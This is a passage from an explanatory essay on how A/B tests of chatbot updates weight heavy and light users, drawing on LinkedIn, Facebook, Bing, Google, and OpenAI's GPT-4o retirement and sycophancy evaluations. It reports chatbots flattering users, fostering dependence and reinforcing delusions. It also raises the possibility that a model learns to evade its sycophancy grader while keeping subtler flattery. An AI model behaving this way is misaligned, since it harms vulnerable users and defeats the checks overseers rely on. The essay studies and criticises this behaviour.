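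The loss grows quickly when some users visit even less often. Suppose the company also has 500 users who open the chatbot one day a year. Only nine or ten would appear in a seven-day test, and each would count for 53 people. The effective sample size would fall to about 76, even though the test enrolled slightly more people. In Wang and colleagues' experience, extremely light users make up a significant proportion of many websites' users.

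Unlike the jackknife correction, this method also requires an estimate of each person's chance of appearing, and the test data are a poor basis for one. Everyone in the sample visited at least once, so a monthly user who happens to appear in a seven-day test seems to visit at least one day in seven. An analyst who relied on that rate would give this person a weight of 1.5 instead of 4.7. The company needs logs from before the test, but new users have none.

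Inverse weighting also suits some metrics better than others. It works for messages per active day, because monthly users who stay away this week would probably write about as much per visit as those who come. It overcorrects total messages, because people who stayed away sent none. In the example, it would raise the average from the true 14.5 messages per person to 16.9. For that metric, the company should divide the total by all 1,000 people.

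Reweighting cannot account for people who had no chance of appearing in the test. Someone who has left for good would need a weight of one divided by zero, and reweighting the remaining users does not reveal what that person would have thought of the new version.

### Measuring inequality directly

LinkedIn, the professional networking site, measures whether a new version spreads use more or less evenly. According to *Fairness Through Experimentation* (Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues, 2020), it calculates the Atkinson index, which economists use to compare incomes between countries, for each arm of its A/B tests. If *x* is a person's messages or visits, the index is

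*A* = 1 − (average of *x*^(1 − *ε*))^(1/(1 − *ε*)) ÷ (average of *x*)

The index is zero when everyone has the same amount and rises with inequality. The number *ε* (epsilon) sets how much the decision-maker dislikes inequality. At *ε* = 0 the index is always zero, and only the total matters.

Suppose ten people each visit a site once a day, and a new feature doubles the total to 20 visits. If everyone visits twice, the index stays at zero. If four people visit five times each and the other six stop coming, a conventional test shows the same average gain. With *ε* = 0.5, the formula averages the square roots of the visit counts, squares the result, divides it by the plain average and subtracts that from 1, which gives an index of 0.6. LinkedIn's researchers treat the index as a discount on the total, so these 20 visits count as only 8 equally shared visits, fewer than the original ten.

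The update in the running example has a milder version of this problem. If each person sends their group's average number of messages and *ε* is 0.5, the index rises from 0.637 to 0.661. After the discount for inequality, the 3.2% gain in messages becomes a 3.6% loss. The gain and the extra inequality cancel out when *ε* is about 0.3, so only a manager who cares less than that about inequality would launch the update.

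To choose *ε*, LinkedIn shows decision-makers pairs of simple distributions and asks how much of the total they would give up for a more equal one. Saint-Jacques and colleagues take a rise of 0.01 in the index to mean that a decision-maker with that *ε* would rather lose 1% of sessions than launch the feature. This reading is accurate only when the index starts near zero. In the running example, the index starts at 0.637, so only 0.363 of the total remains after the discount, and a rise of 0.01 removes nearly 3% of that remainder.

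The index can mislead if it covers only the people in the test. Saint-Jacques and colleagues imagine a site with barely, moderately and highly engaged members. A test that excludes the barely engaged and helps only the moderately engaged reduces inequality among its participants but widens the gap between them and the people left out. LinkedIn therefore scales up the results to everyone the feature is meant for and adds the existing figures for other members. This works if the feature never reaches those members. A chatbot update eventually reaches everyone, including people who did not use the chatbot during the test, and existing figures cannot show how they will react.

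LinkedIn analysed every experiment from more than a year this way. Each month a team picked those with the largest effects on inequality, in either direction, and met the people who had run them, who often had not intended those effects. Many changes that looked neutral on average still affected some users. One attempt to promote a feature did not reduce average use of the rest of the site but made engagement more unequal, and LinkedIn eventually cancelled it.

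Other changes helped the least active members. Instant alerts about new jobs raised applications and narrowed the gap between members with strong professional networks and those with weak ones, who were less likely to hear about jobs from contacts. Faster pages and a version of the app for slow connections also made engagement more equal. LinkedIn multiplied the published figures for the job alerts by a random number to keep them confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how large those effects were. More equal engagement also does not prove that members benefited more equally.

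The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises similar research on Twitter that compared seven inequality metrics and found them a useful complement to comparisons between demographic groups. Inequality metrics do not require groups to be named in advance, so they can reveal a gap nobody thought to look for.

### Facebook's "Sparing Sharing"

The Wall Street Journal's *Facebook Executives Shut Down Efforts to Make the Site Less Divisive* (Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2020) describes the argument that followed when Facebook considered limiting the influence of its most active users in 2017. Facebook ranked the posts in people's feeds partly by engagement, so someone who liked, shared or commented on 1,500 items had more influence than someone who interacted with 15. A few very active people could therefore drown out everyone else.

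These hyperactive accounts were far more partisan than the average user. Some were active for up to 20 hours a day, which suggested bots or people working in shifts. Carlos Gomez Uribe, who had run Netflix's recommendation system, arrived in January 2017 to lead the team that dealt with problems such as spam and fake news in the feed. Within months he was pushing to reduce the influence of hyperactive users.

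His team championed a proposal called "Sparing Sharing", which would have reduced the spread of content that hyperactive users favoured disproportionately. Content popular with the far right and far left would have lost the most reach, and people in the middle would have gained influence. Facebook's data scientists also thought it would strengthen the site's defences against spam and coordinated manipulation of the kind Russia attempted during the 2016 election.

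Joel Kaplan, Facebook's policy chief, and other executives objected that the rule would punish enthusiasm. According to people who heard him, Kaplan asked what would happen to a Girl Scout troop whose members became super-sharers to promote their cookies. He later told the reporters that he did not remember the example but had worried about publishers with enthusiastic followings. Such changes also faced a political objection. Facebook had found more of these accounts and publishers on the American far right than on the far left, so even apparently neutral rules affected conservatives more.

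The dispute went to Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, who heard both sides in a short meeting. He approved the proposal but told the team to cut its weighting by 80%, and asked them not to bring him anything like it again. Uribe left within the year. He confirmed to the reporters that he had advocated the proposal, and said he left because executives focused narrowly on how such changes would affect American politics. He said that in other countries the changes did not mainly affect conservatives.

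In June 2017 Facebook announced a narrower rule. *Showing More Informative Links in News Feed* (Mosseri, 2017) says the site would demote links shared unusually often by a "tiny group" who made vast numbers of public posts a day. Fortune (2017) put the group at about 0.1% of people, who shared more than 50 posts a day. The announcement does not mention Sparing Sharing, and Horwitz and Seetharaman do not mention the announcement, so the new rule and Sparing Sharing may have been separate measures.

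Sparing Sharing was a rule for ranking Facebook posts, not a correction to an A/B test. A like on Facebook helps decide which posts other people see, so someone can run hundreds of accounts to spread a message. A chatbot user who doesn't know about an A/B test has no reason to manipulate it. The argument about spam and propaganda, one of the strongest for Sparing Sharing, is therefore much weaker for chatbot tests.

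The arithmetic does carry over. Adding up activity gives a person with 1,500 interactions 100 times the weight of a person with 15, just as adding up messages favours daily users over monthly ones. The difficulty of agreeing on a correction carries over too, because any new weighting shifts influence from some people to others. If heavy and light users want different things, the choice of weights partly decides the result. Zuckerberg's compromise also shows that a correction can be partial, although nobody has published what the remaining fifth of the weighting achieved.

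### The case for leaving heavy users their weight

Kaplan's objection is stronger for chatbots than for news feeds, because most heavy users of a chatbot are people who find many uses for it. They also know it better. Suppose one answer in 100 contains a serious error. In the invented population, a daily user gets about 18 answers a day and meets such an error every five or six days, while a monthly user gets about one answer every ten days and might wait nearly three years. A test that counted everyone equally could give little weight to the people most likely to notice a rare fault.

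Heavy users also have more at stake. Someone who relies on a chatbot for eight hours of work a day loses more from a bad update than someone who uses it to plan a holiday. If every message is worth about the same to its sender, the total benefit is roughly proportional to the number of messages, and a usage metric weights people correctly.

The hundredth message of the week is probably worth less to its sender than a monthly user's only question is to that user. The Atkinson index can account for this diminishing return. At *ε* = 0.5, it takes the square root of each user's message count, so a daily user who sends 180 times as many messages as a monthly user counts for about 13 times as much. Nobody has measured how quickly the value of a message falls, so choosing *ε* is a judgment. This weighting also assumes that more use means more benefit, which is least certain for the heaviest users,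 some of whom show signs of dependence.

A third argument is that heavy users often pay, and a company that ignored its customers in favour of people who use the free version once a month might go out of business. But most chatbot subscriptions charge a flat monthly fee, so payment is a reason to count a subscriber more than a free user, not to count one subscriber 20 times as much as another. A company that wants to protect revenue can report results for subscribers separately.

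### The retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 tests these arguments, because a small group of paying users was intensely attached to the model. Their protests had led Altman to restore it in August 2025. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one of them, a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Altman said at the time that OpenAI would watch how many people used the model when deciding when to retire it, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

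On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on February 13. It explained that most usage had moved to GPT-5.2 and that "only 0.1% of users" still chose GPT-4o each day. In this count, someone who had organized their working day around GPT-4o, or thought of it as a friend, had the same weight as someone who had opened ChatGPT once for a simple unit conversion.

The estimated size of the group depends on how many users are assumed. Quiroz-Gutierrez put it at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. In February 2026 OpenAI reported more than 900 million weekly users, which would put the upper limit at roughly 900,000. But only paying users could still choose GPT-4o, and OpenAI had just over 50 million consumer subscribers. The group was therefore somewhere between 0.2% and 1.8% of subscribers, or two to 18 times the published 0.1%.

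The count also treated everyone who stayed on the default model as if they had chosen it. Someone who picked GPT-4o once a week appeared in the figure on only one day in seven, and anyone who cancelled after the first removal did not appear at all. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) recounts that, from September 2025, ChatGPT could switch to another model when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, whatever model the user had selected. Some people may have stopped choosing GPT-4o because of this.

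The attachment was real, at least among those who protested. Wu collected 61,846 original posts with the hashtag #keep4o from X between August 2025 and March 2026 and used a language model to classify them. Of the 22,879 that gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, 31% cited its style or the quality of its answers, and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent alternative. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts and found signs of relational attachment in about 27% and of practical dependence, such as relying on the model for work, in about 13%.

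Counting these posts also gives more weight to people who post often. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts, an average of almost ten each, so the number of posts makes the movement look larger than it was. Neither study provides evidence about people who used GPT-4o but did not post.

Weighting people by use would probably not have saved the model. If the 0.1% had each sent 20 times as many messages as the average user, they would still have supplied only about 2% of all messages. Neither a head count nor a message count measures how much a person would mind losing something. Many of the protesters had the usual grounds for giving heavy users more weight, since they knew the model well, said they depended on it and were paying for it. Those claims outweighed the numbers in August but not in January.

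OpenAI probably didn't retire GPT-4o only because few people used it. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much*, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, says that OpenAI officials found it hard to contain the model's potential for harm and preferred to move people to safer models. A California judge had just consolidated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, had mental breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone. But one user credited GPT-4o with talking him out of suicide.

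People who depend on a model lose the most when it is withdrawn, which is a reason to give them more weight. But if the model encouraged that dependence, their wish to keep the model is weaker evidence that it was good for them. Adjusting the weights cannot settle what their votes mean, because it only changes how many votes each person has.

A company can also avoid some of these conflicts by offering users a choice instead of a single winner. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's supporters shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that users can now choose a friendlier style and adjust the chatbot's warmth. Many supporters did not accept this as a replacement. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese-language report, describes an October 2026 proposal that OpenAI publish the weights of its retired models (the trained models themselves, without the data or methods behind them). Supporters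 could then run GPT-4o at their own expense without deciding which model other users get, but OpenAI could no longer add safeguards or withdraw it.

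## Deciding whether to launch, and checking afterwards

However a company weights its users, it still has to decide whether to launch the new version to everyone. It can write down beforehand which results would lead it to launch, or wait for the results and argue about what they mean.

### A launch rule

Deciding beforehand matters because a test produces many metrics. If a team looks at 20 independent metrics and the new version changes none of them, there is still a 40% chance that at least one will show a statistically significant gain. A team that wants to launch can then use that gain to justify the decision.

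A launch rule has to settle which metric must rise, which must not fall, who can block the launch, and what happens when the numbers and the experts disagree. The company with the invented population could adopt a rule like this:

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| What must rise | The share of enrolled people who return at least once a week, over a four-week test |
| What must not fall | The same share among light users, by more than one percentage point |
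| What must stay within a limit | The share of sampled answers that flatter the user |
| Who can block | The team that tests the model's tone |
| If that team objects but the numbers look good | The company waits until it has measured what the team noticed |

The rule should also fix the length of the test, because early trends in the results are often illusions. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, an account of puzzling results at Microsoft, show a graph on which a change's effect seems to improve steadily for four days. A team could extend the line and predict a gain by the sixth day, but each point combines all the data so far, and the early points rest on very little. The paper also reports that only about a third of the ideas Microsoft tested improved the metric they were meant to improve, so a rule that rejects most candidates may be working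 properly.

It matters whether "must not fall" forbids any fall or only statistically significant ones. The update that 900 of the 1,000 people use less lowers the share who return from 42.5% to 39.5%. In a test with 1,000 people in each arm, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 18% of the time, so a rule that forbids only significant falls would approve the update.

A stricter rule requires the test to show that any fall is smaller than one point. Here the data are compatible with anything from a fall of seven points to a rise of one, so the update fails. But this rule needs a much bigger test. An update that changed nothing would need about 38,000 people in each arm to pass four times out of five.

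### Bing's faulty search results

A launch rule also fails if it uses the wrong metric. Kohavi and colleagues describe an experiment at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, in which a bug gave people very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10%, and revenue per user rose by more than 30%. Two of Bing's main goals were its share of all searches and its revenue per search, so a rule based on the short-term numbers would have led the company to make its search engine worse.

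People searched more because they had not found what they wanted. They clicked on more ads because the ads looked relevant beside the bad results. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop raising its prices, earning more at first and then losing customers to competitors.

They explain the error by splitting the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × distinct queries per session

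Bing's team made sessions per user its key metric, reasoning that satisfied people come back more often. A session ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users doesn't work as the metric in an A/B test, because the company decides how many people go into each arm. Queries per session are ambiguous, because people may search more when they are struggling and less when they have given up.

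Suppose the bug raised queries per session by 15% and cut sessions per user by 3%. Queries per user would rise by about 12%. If sessions kept falling by 3% a month, queries per user would drop below their original level in the fifth month, long after most tests have ended.

According to *Introduction and motivation*, a textbook chapter on online experiments, Bing weighs revenue against sessions per user and other signs of a good experience in one overall evaluation criterion, a formula that the company agrees on before the test. The outcome depends on the weights. If the bug had raised revenue by 30% and cut sessions per user by 3%, it would have been rejected only if each 1% of sessions counted for more than 10% of revenue.

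Sessions per user is a better metric than messages for a chatbot too, but it still favors frequent users. In the invented population, if each person has one session per active day, the daily users supply 59% of the sessions. Sessions per user also protects only against versions that make people work harder for the same answer. It is closely related to daily return, the measure on which OpenAI's employees said that HH did well, so the sycophantic update might have passed a test on Bing's metric as well.

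### How Google measured what users learn

Some effects take months to appear. If Google shows more ads, people click on more of them in the first weeks, but if the ads are poor, people gradually learn to ignore all ads, including the good ones. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015), in *Focus on the Long-Term*, define the long-term effect of a change as its impact once everyone has it and has changed their behaviour in response.

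Running an A/B test for longer isn't enough to isolate this learning. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that the direct effect of extra ads varies with the season and with other changes to the site. Those variations can be larger than the learning itself.

Their solution is to follow the A/B test with a period in which both groups get the same version. One group sees more ads than the other for about three months, and then both see the same number. Any remaining difference in how often the groups click must come from what they learned earlier.

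This gives no answer until the end, so Google added a way to measure the learning as it happens. Each day it shows the extra ads to a new random group who have almost always seen the normal number, and compares them with the people who have seen extra ads all along. Both groups get the same page that day, so the difference between them shows how much the long exposure has changed people.

In ten such studies, people's willingness to click moved towards a new level at a slowing rate. Suppose half of the change happens in 30 days. A one-week test would catch about 15% of it, a two-week test 28% and a three-month study 88%. If extra ads raised revenue by 5% at first but people ended up clicking 8% less, Google would lose about 3%, though a short test would show a gain.

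The studies affected what Google launched. In 2011 it changed its ad ranking to give more weight to people's satisfaction after they click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say helped both users and the business.

A chatbot company could use the same design to look for dependence. It could give one group a warmer model for three months and then put both groups on the same model. If the first group still asked for more reassurance, the warmer model would have changed what they wanted, not only how they used it. But Google identified people by browser cookies, which people can delete, so its studies followed only those whose cookies survived. A chatbot study would need to keep counting people who stopped using the chatbot.

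### What a holdout shows and what it costs

After a launch, the company can learn whether the decision was right by keeping some users on the old version for months, as a holdout. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog points out that a holdout, unlike an A/B test before a launch, measures the eventual effect of a decision already made.

A holdout that lasted through the five launches of the earlier example would give these results for every 1,000 people who were using the chatbot at the start, if nobody left for any other reason:

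| | Holdout, still on the original version | Everyone else, after five launches |
|---|---|---|
| People still using the chatbot | 1,000 | 597 |
| Messages per week | 14,520 | 17,379 |
| Share of the original 1,000 who come in a given week | 42.5% | 34.0% |

The holdout shows how many people have left, but a company that compared only message counts would see a gain and judge the launch a success. The longer comparison a holdout provides does not make the metric fairer to light users.

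It also has to be large. A company with a million users that holds back 1% of them can reliably detect only changes of at least about 7% in messages, or about 1.4 percentage points in the weekly return rate. Waiting doesn't always help. Kohavi and colleagues found that for several of Bing's key metrics, the margin of error did not shrink as a test ran longer, even though more people joined it.

A holdout also deprives some users of improvements and requires engineers to keep an old model running and secure. If rivals improve, some people in the holdout will leave because their version has become outdated, which makes the new version look better than it is. A company also can't ethically keep people on a version that it now considers dangerous. And a holdout can't include anyone who left before it began.

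### What OpenAI promised in May 2025

When OpenAI launched the sycophantic update, it followed an informal rule that good test results outweighed the doubts of its expert testers. In its May 2 post, OpenAI said it would explicitly approve the model's behaviour before each launch, and that problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality could now block a release. It committed to blocking launches on the basis of "proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

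It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process, improve its A/B tests and give more weight to hands-on testing. It would announce small updates and list their known limitations. "In some cases" it would add an alpha phase, in which people who wanted to give feedback could try a model before its launch.

The commitment on blocking launches matters most because it changes what happens when numbers and judgement conflict. But OpenAI did not say who could block a launch or how serious a problem had to be. Without a threshold, the same people still make the same judgement, though they now have a public promise to keep.

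Unlike users in an A/B test, alpha testers know that they are judging a new model and can explain what they dislike. But they also choose to take part, so they are probably keener than most users. If the 100 daily users in the invented population were five times as likely to volunteer as everyone else, they would make up 36% of the testers.

### Sycophancy in GPT-5

OpenAI kept its promise to test for sycophancy with its next major model, GPT-5, in August 2025. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety report for the model, gives results for the fast version, which replaced GPT-4o. On prepared conversations designed to resemble real use, the fast version scored 0.052 for sycophancy, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better).

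OpenAI also measured sycophancy among live users by taking a random sample of answers from early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users. In May, OpenAI had said that its A/B tests lacked the right signals to detect sycophancy, and this measurement filled that gap. It was based on the answers themselves, whereas ratings and return visits measure only how users responded to them.

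Sampling answers rather than users still gives heavy users most of the weight. In the invented population, 87% of the sampled answers would come from conversations with daily users. If sycophancy started out equally common in everyone's answers, then fell by 75% for daily users but only 20% for everyone else, it would fall by about 68% overall. OpenAI's split between free and paying users is useful, but a split by frequency of use would show whether light users benefited as much.

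OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training, which probably helped to reduce the problem. But this has the same weakness as the thumbs ratings. If OpenAI trained and tested the model with the same grader, the model could learn to avoid the flattery the grader detects while keeping subtler kinds. The live results are somewhat better evidence because real conversations are more varied, but OpenAI hasn't said how it identified sycophancy in them.

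Users also kept influencing GPT-5 between launches. ChatGPT used software called a router to decide whether a fast or a slower, more careful model should answer each message. OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals such as which answers people preferred and when they switched models by hand. These implicit votes take effect without a launch decision, so a rule that covers only launches would miss them.

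### Code Orange

The less sycophantic model created a commercial problem. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people who could see the message told Hill and Valentino-DeVries about it. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that users were not connecting with the safer chatbot. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

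A goal of this kind doesn't specify whose use should grow. On an average day, 153 people in the invented population use the chatbot, so a 5% rise means about eight more. The company could get them in several ways:

| Who supplies the extra eight people a day | What would have to change |
|---|---|
| Daily users | They come on about 98% of days, up from 90% |
| Weekly users | They come about every six days instead of every seven |
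| Monthly users | They come about every 22 days instead of every 30 |
| New users | Eight or nine people join and come almost every day |

A monthly user who finds a second use for the chatbot has probably gained something, while a daily user who can no longer skip a weekend may not have. Daily active users would rise by the same amount in both cases.

The goal was a company-wide target, not a rule for individual launches, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries don't connect it to a decision about a particular model. Still, a team that has to raise daily use by the end of the year has a reason to prefer the candidate model that brings people back. The promises made in May were supposed to restrain that preference.

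On October 3 of the same month, OpenAI updated its default model to respond better to people in distress, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that unsatisfactory responses fell by 65% to 80%. From a sample of conversations, the company also estimated that 0.07% of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a week. A share that small would hardly affect an engagement metric, so a launch rule needs separate checks for rare harms.

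OpenAI's most recent direct statement of its aim appears to date from that November, when spokesperson Hannah Wong told the two reporters that the company wanted "healthy engagement" and was building ChatGPT to help people thrive and reach their goals. She also repeated the August statement's reason for tracking whether people return, so the return rate remained an official measure of success after the sycophancy affair.

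### Conflicting tests in 2026

In a March 2026 system card, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3 Instant did worse than its predecessor on prepared questions about self-harm, but that its safety review during live experiments had found no increase in bad answers on the subject. OpenAI released the model and promised to investigate why the results differed.

The same thing happened in August. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for an update of ChatGPT's default models, reports tests in which software played a troubled user over a long conversation. The table compares how often replies broke OpenAI's policies for the new GPT-5.6 Sol, which serves Plus and Pro subscribers, and for the previous default.

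| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.9% | 1.9% |
| Emotional reliance | 1.1% | 3.9% |
| Self-harm | 3.3% | 9.9% |

OpenAI made these conversations difficult on purpose, so the figures don't measure how often ordinary users get such replies. The threefold rise on self-harm was statistically significant, and OpenAI treated the other two results as comparable with the earlier ones. It again saw no increase in undesirable answers during live experiments, and it launched the update.

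This case is harder to judge than the one in April 2025. In the live experiments, OpenAI checked directly for harmful answers, whereas the earlier A/B test measured what users liked. The new model also did better on self-harm than the version in use in May 2026, which failed in 14.8% of replies. But OpenAI had promised to let "proxy measurements" block a launch even when live tests looked good, and a simulated conversation about self-harm is a proxy measurement. The card does not explain why this one did not block the launch.

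Live experiments can settle the matter only if they are large enough. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimated that about 0.02% of replies would break its mental health policy. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.02% to 0.03%, a company would need to check about 390,000 replies in each arm. OpenAI has enough traffic for that, but the August card gives no sample size. Without one, a test that finds no increase may mean that there was none or that the test was too small to detect it.

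The July card also describes a way to estimate how often problems will occur before any user sees the new model. OpenAI takes past conversations, deletes the last answer from each, and has the new model write a replacement, which software then checks for problems. When OpenAI applied the method to a model already in use, the estimated rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2.

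The replay method also gives heavy users more weight. OpenAI samples conversations at random from people who let it use their data, so someone with 30 conversations counts 30 times as much as someone with one. The people in those conversations were also reacting to the old model, so the replay can reveal a flattering answer but can't show what the user would have written next, or whether the flattery would have grown over a week.

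OpenAI has published less about sycophancy itself. Its *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) covers emotional reliance but gives no sycophancy score among its safety tests, and the August card has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still run the sycophancy tests it promised, but outsiders can't tell from these two cards whether the default model flatters people more or less than GPT-5 did.

OpenAI did adopt a formal veto for its most capable model, released in September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), versions of Astra have to pass alignment evaluations before employees can use them widely as coding agents. OpenAI emphasises improvements in security boundaries and staying within the limits of a task. A similar veto over how a chatbot treats its users would need an equally definite test.

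### Investigations and lawsuits

State governments have begun to ask about these decisions. The June 2026 subpoena to OpenAI from 42 state attorneys general seeks records on sycophancy, retention and user engagement, according to Méndez and Seetharaman (2026) in *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition* (2026) notes that the investigation is a way of gathering information, not a finding of wrongdoing. OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would engage constructively.

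Florida had already sued on June 1, alleging in its Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) that sycophancy is a design feature of ChatGPT and that the chatbot's memory of past conversations draws people "further and further into engagement".

Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable and engaging to win people's trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI answered that it has strong protections for young people, including parental controls and break reminders, and wants to work with states on industry-wide rules.

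OpenAI also said that teenagers spend an average of less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The allegation is about the heaviest users, and an average doesn't show how much time they spend. If 2% of teenagers spent five hours a day and the others spent nine minutes, the average would still be under 15 minutes. The figure does suggest that very heavy use is not typical, and the states have yet to prove their claims in court.

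### Questions to ask about a claim that users preferred a new model

- **Who was enrolled?** A random sample of active users differs from a group of volunteers, and neither includes people who had already left.
- **How long did the test run?** A result from one week says little about people who come once a month, or about flattery that becomes tiresome after three.
- **Which metric improved, and did the company choose it before the test?** If it looked at dozens, it should say how the others moved.
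- **What were the results by frequency of use?** The company should sort people by how often they came before the test.
- **Who left?** The answer should count everyone enrolled, including those who stopped coming, and a holdout should check it months later.
- **Who could say no?** It helps to know whether that person has ever stopped a launch that had good numbers.
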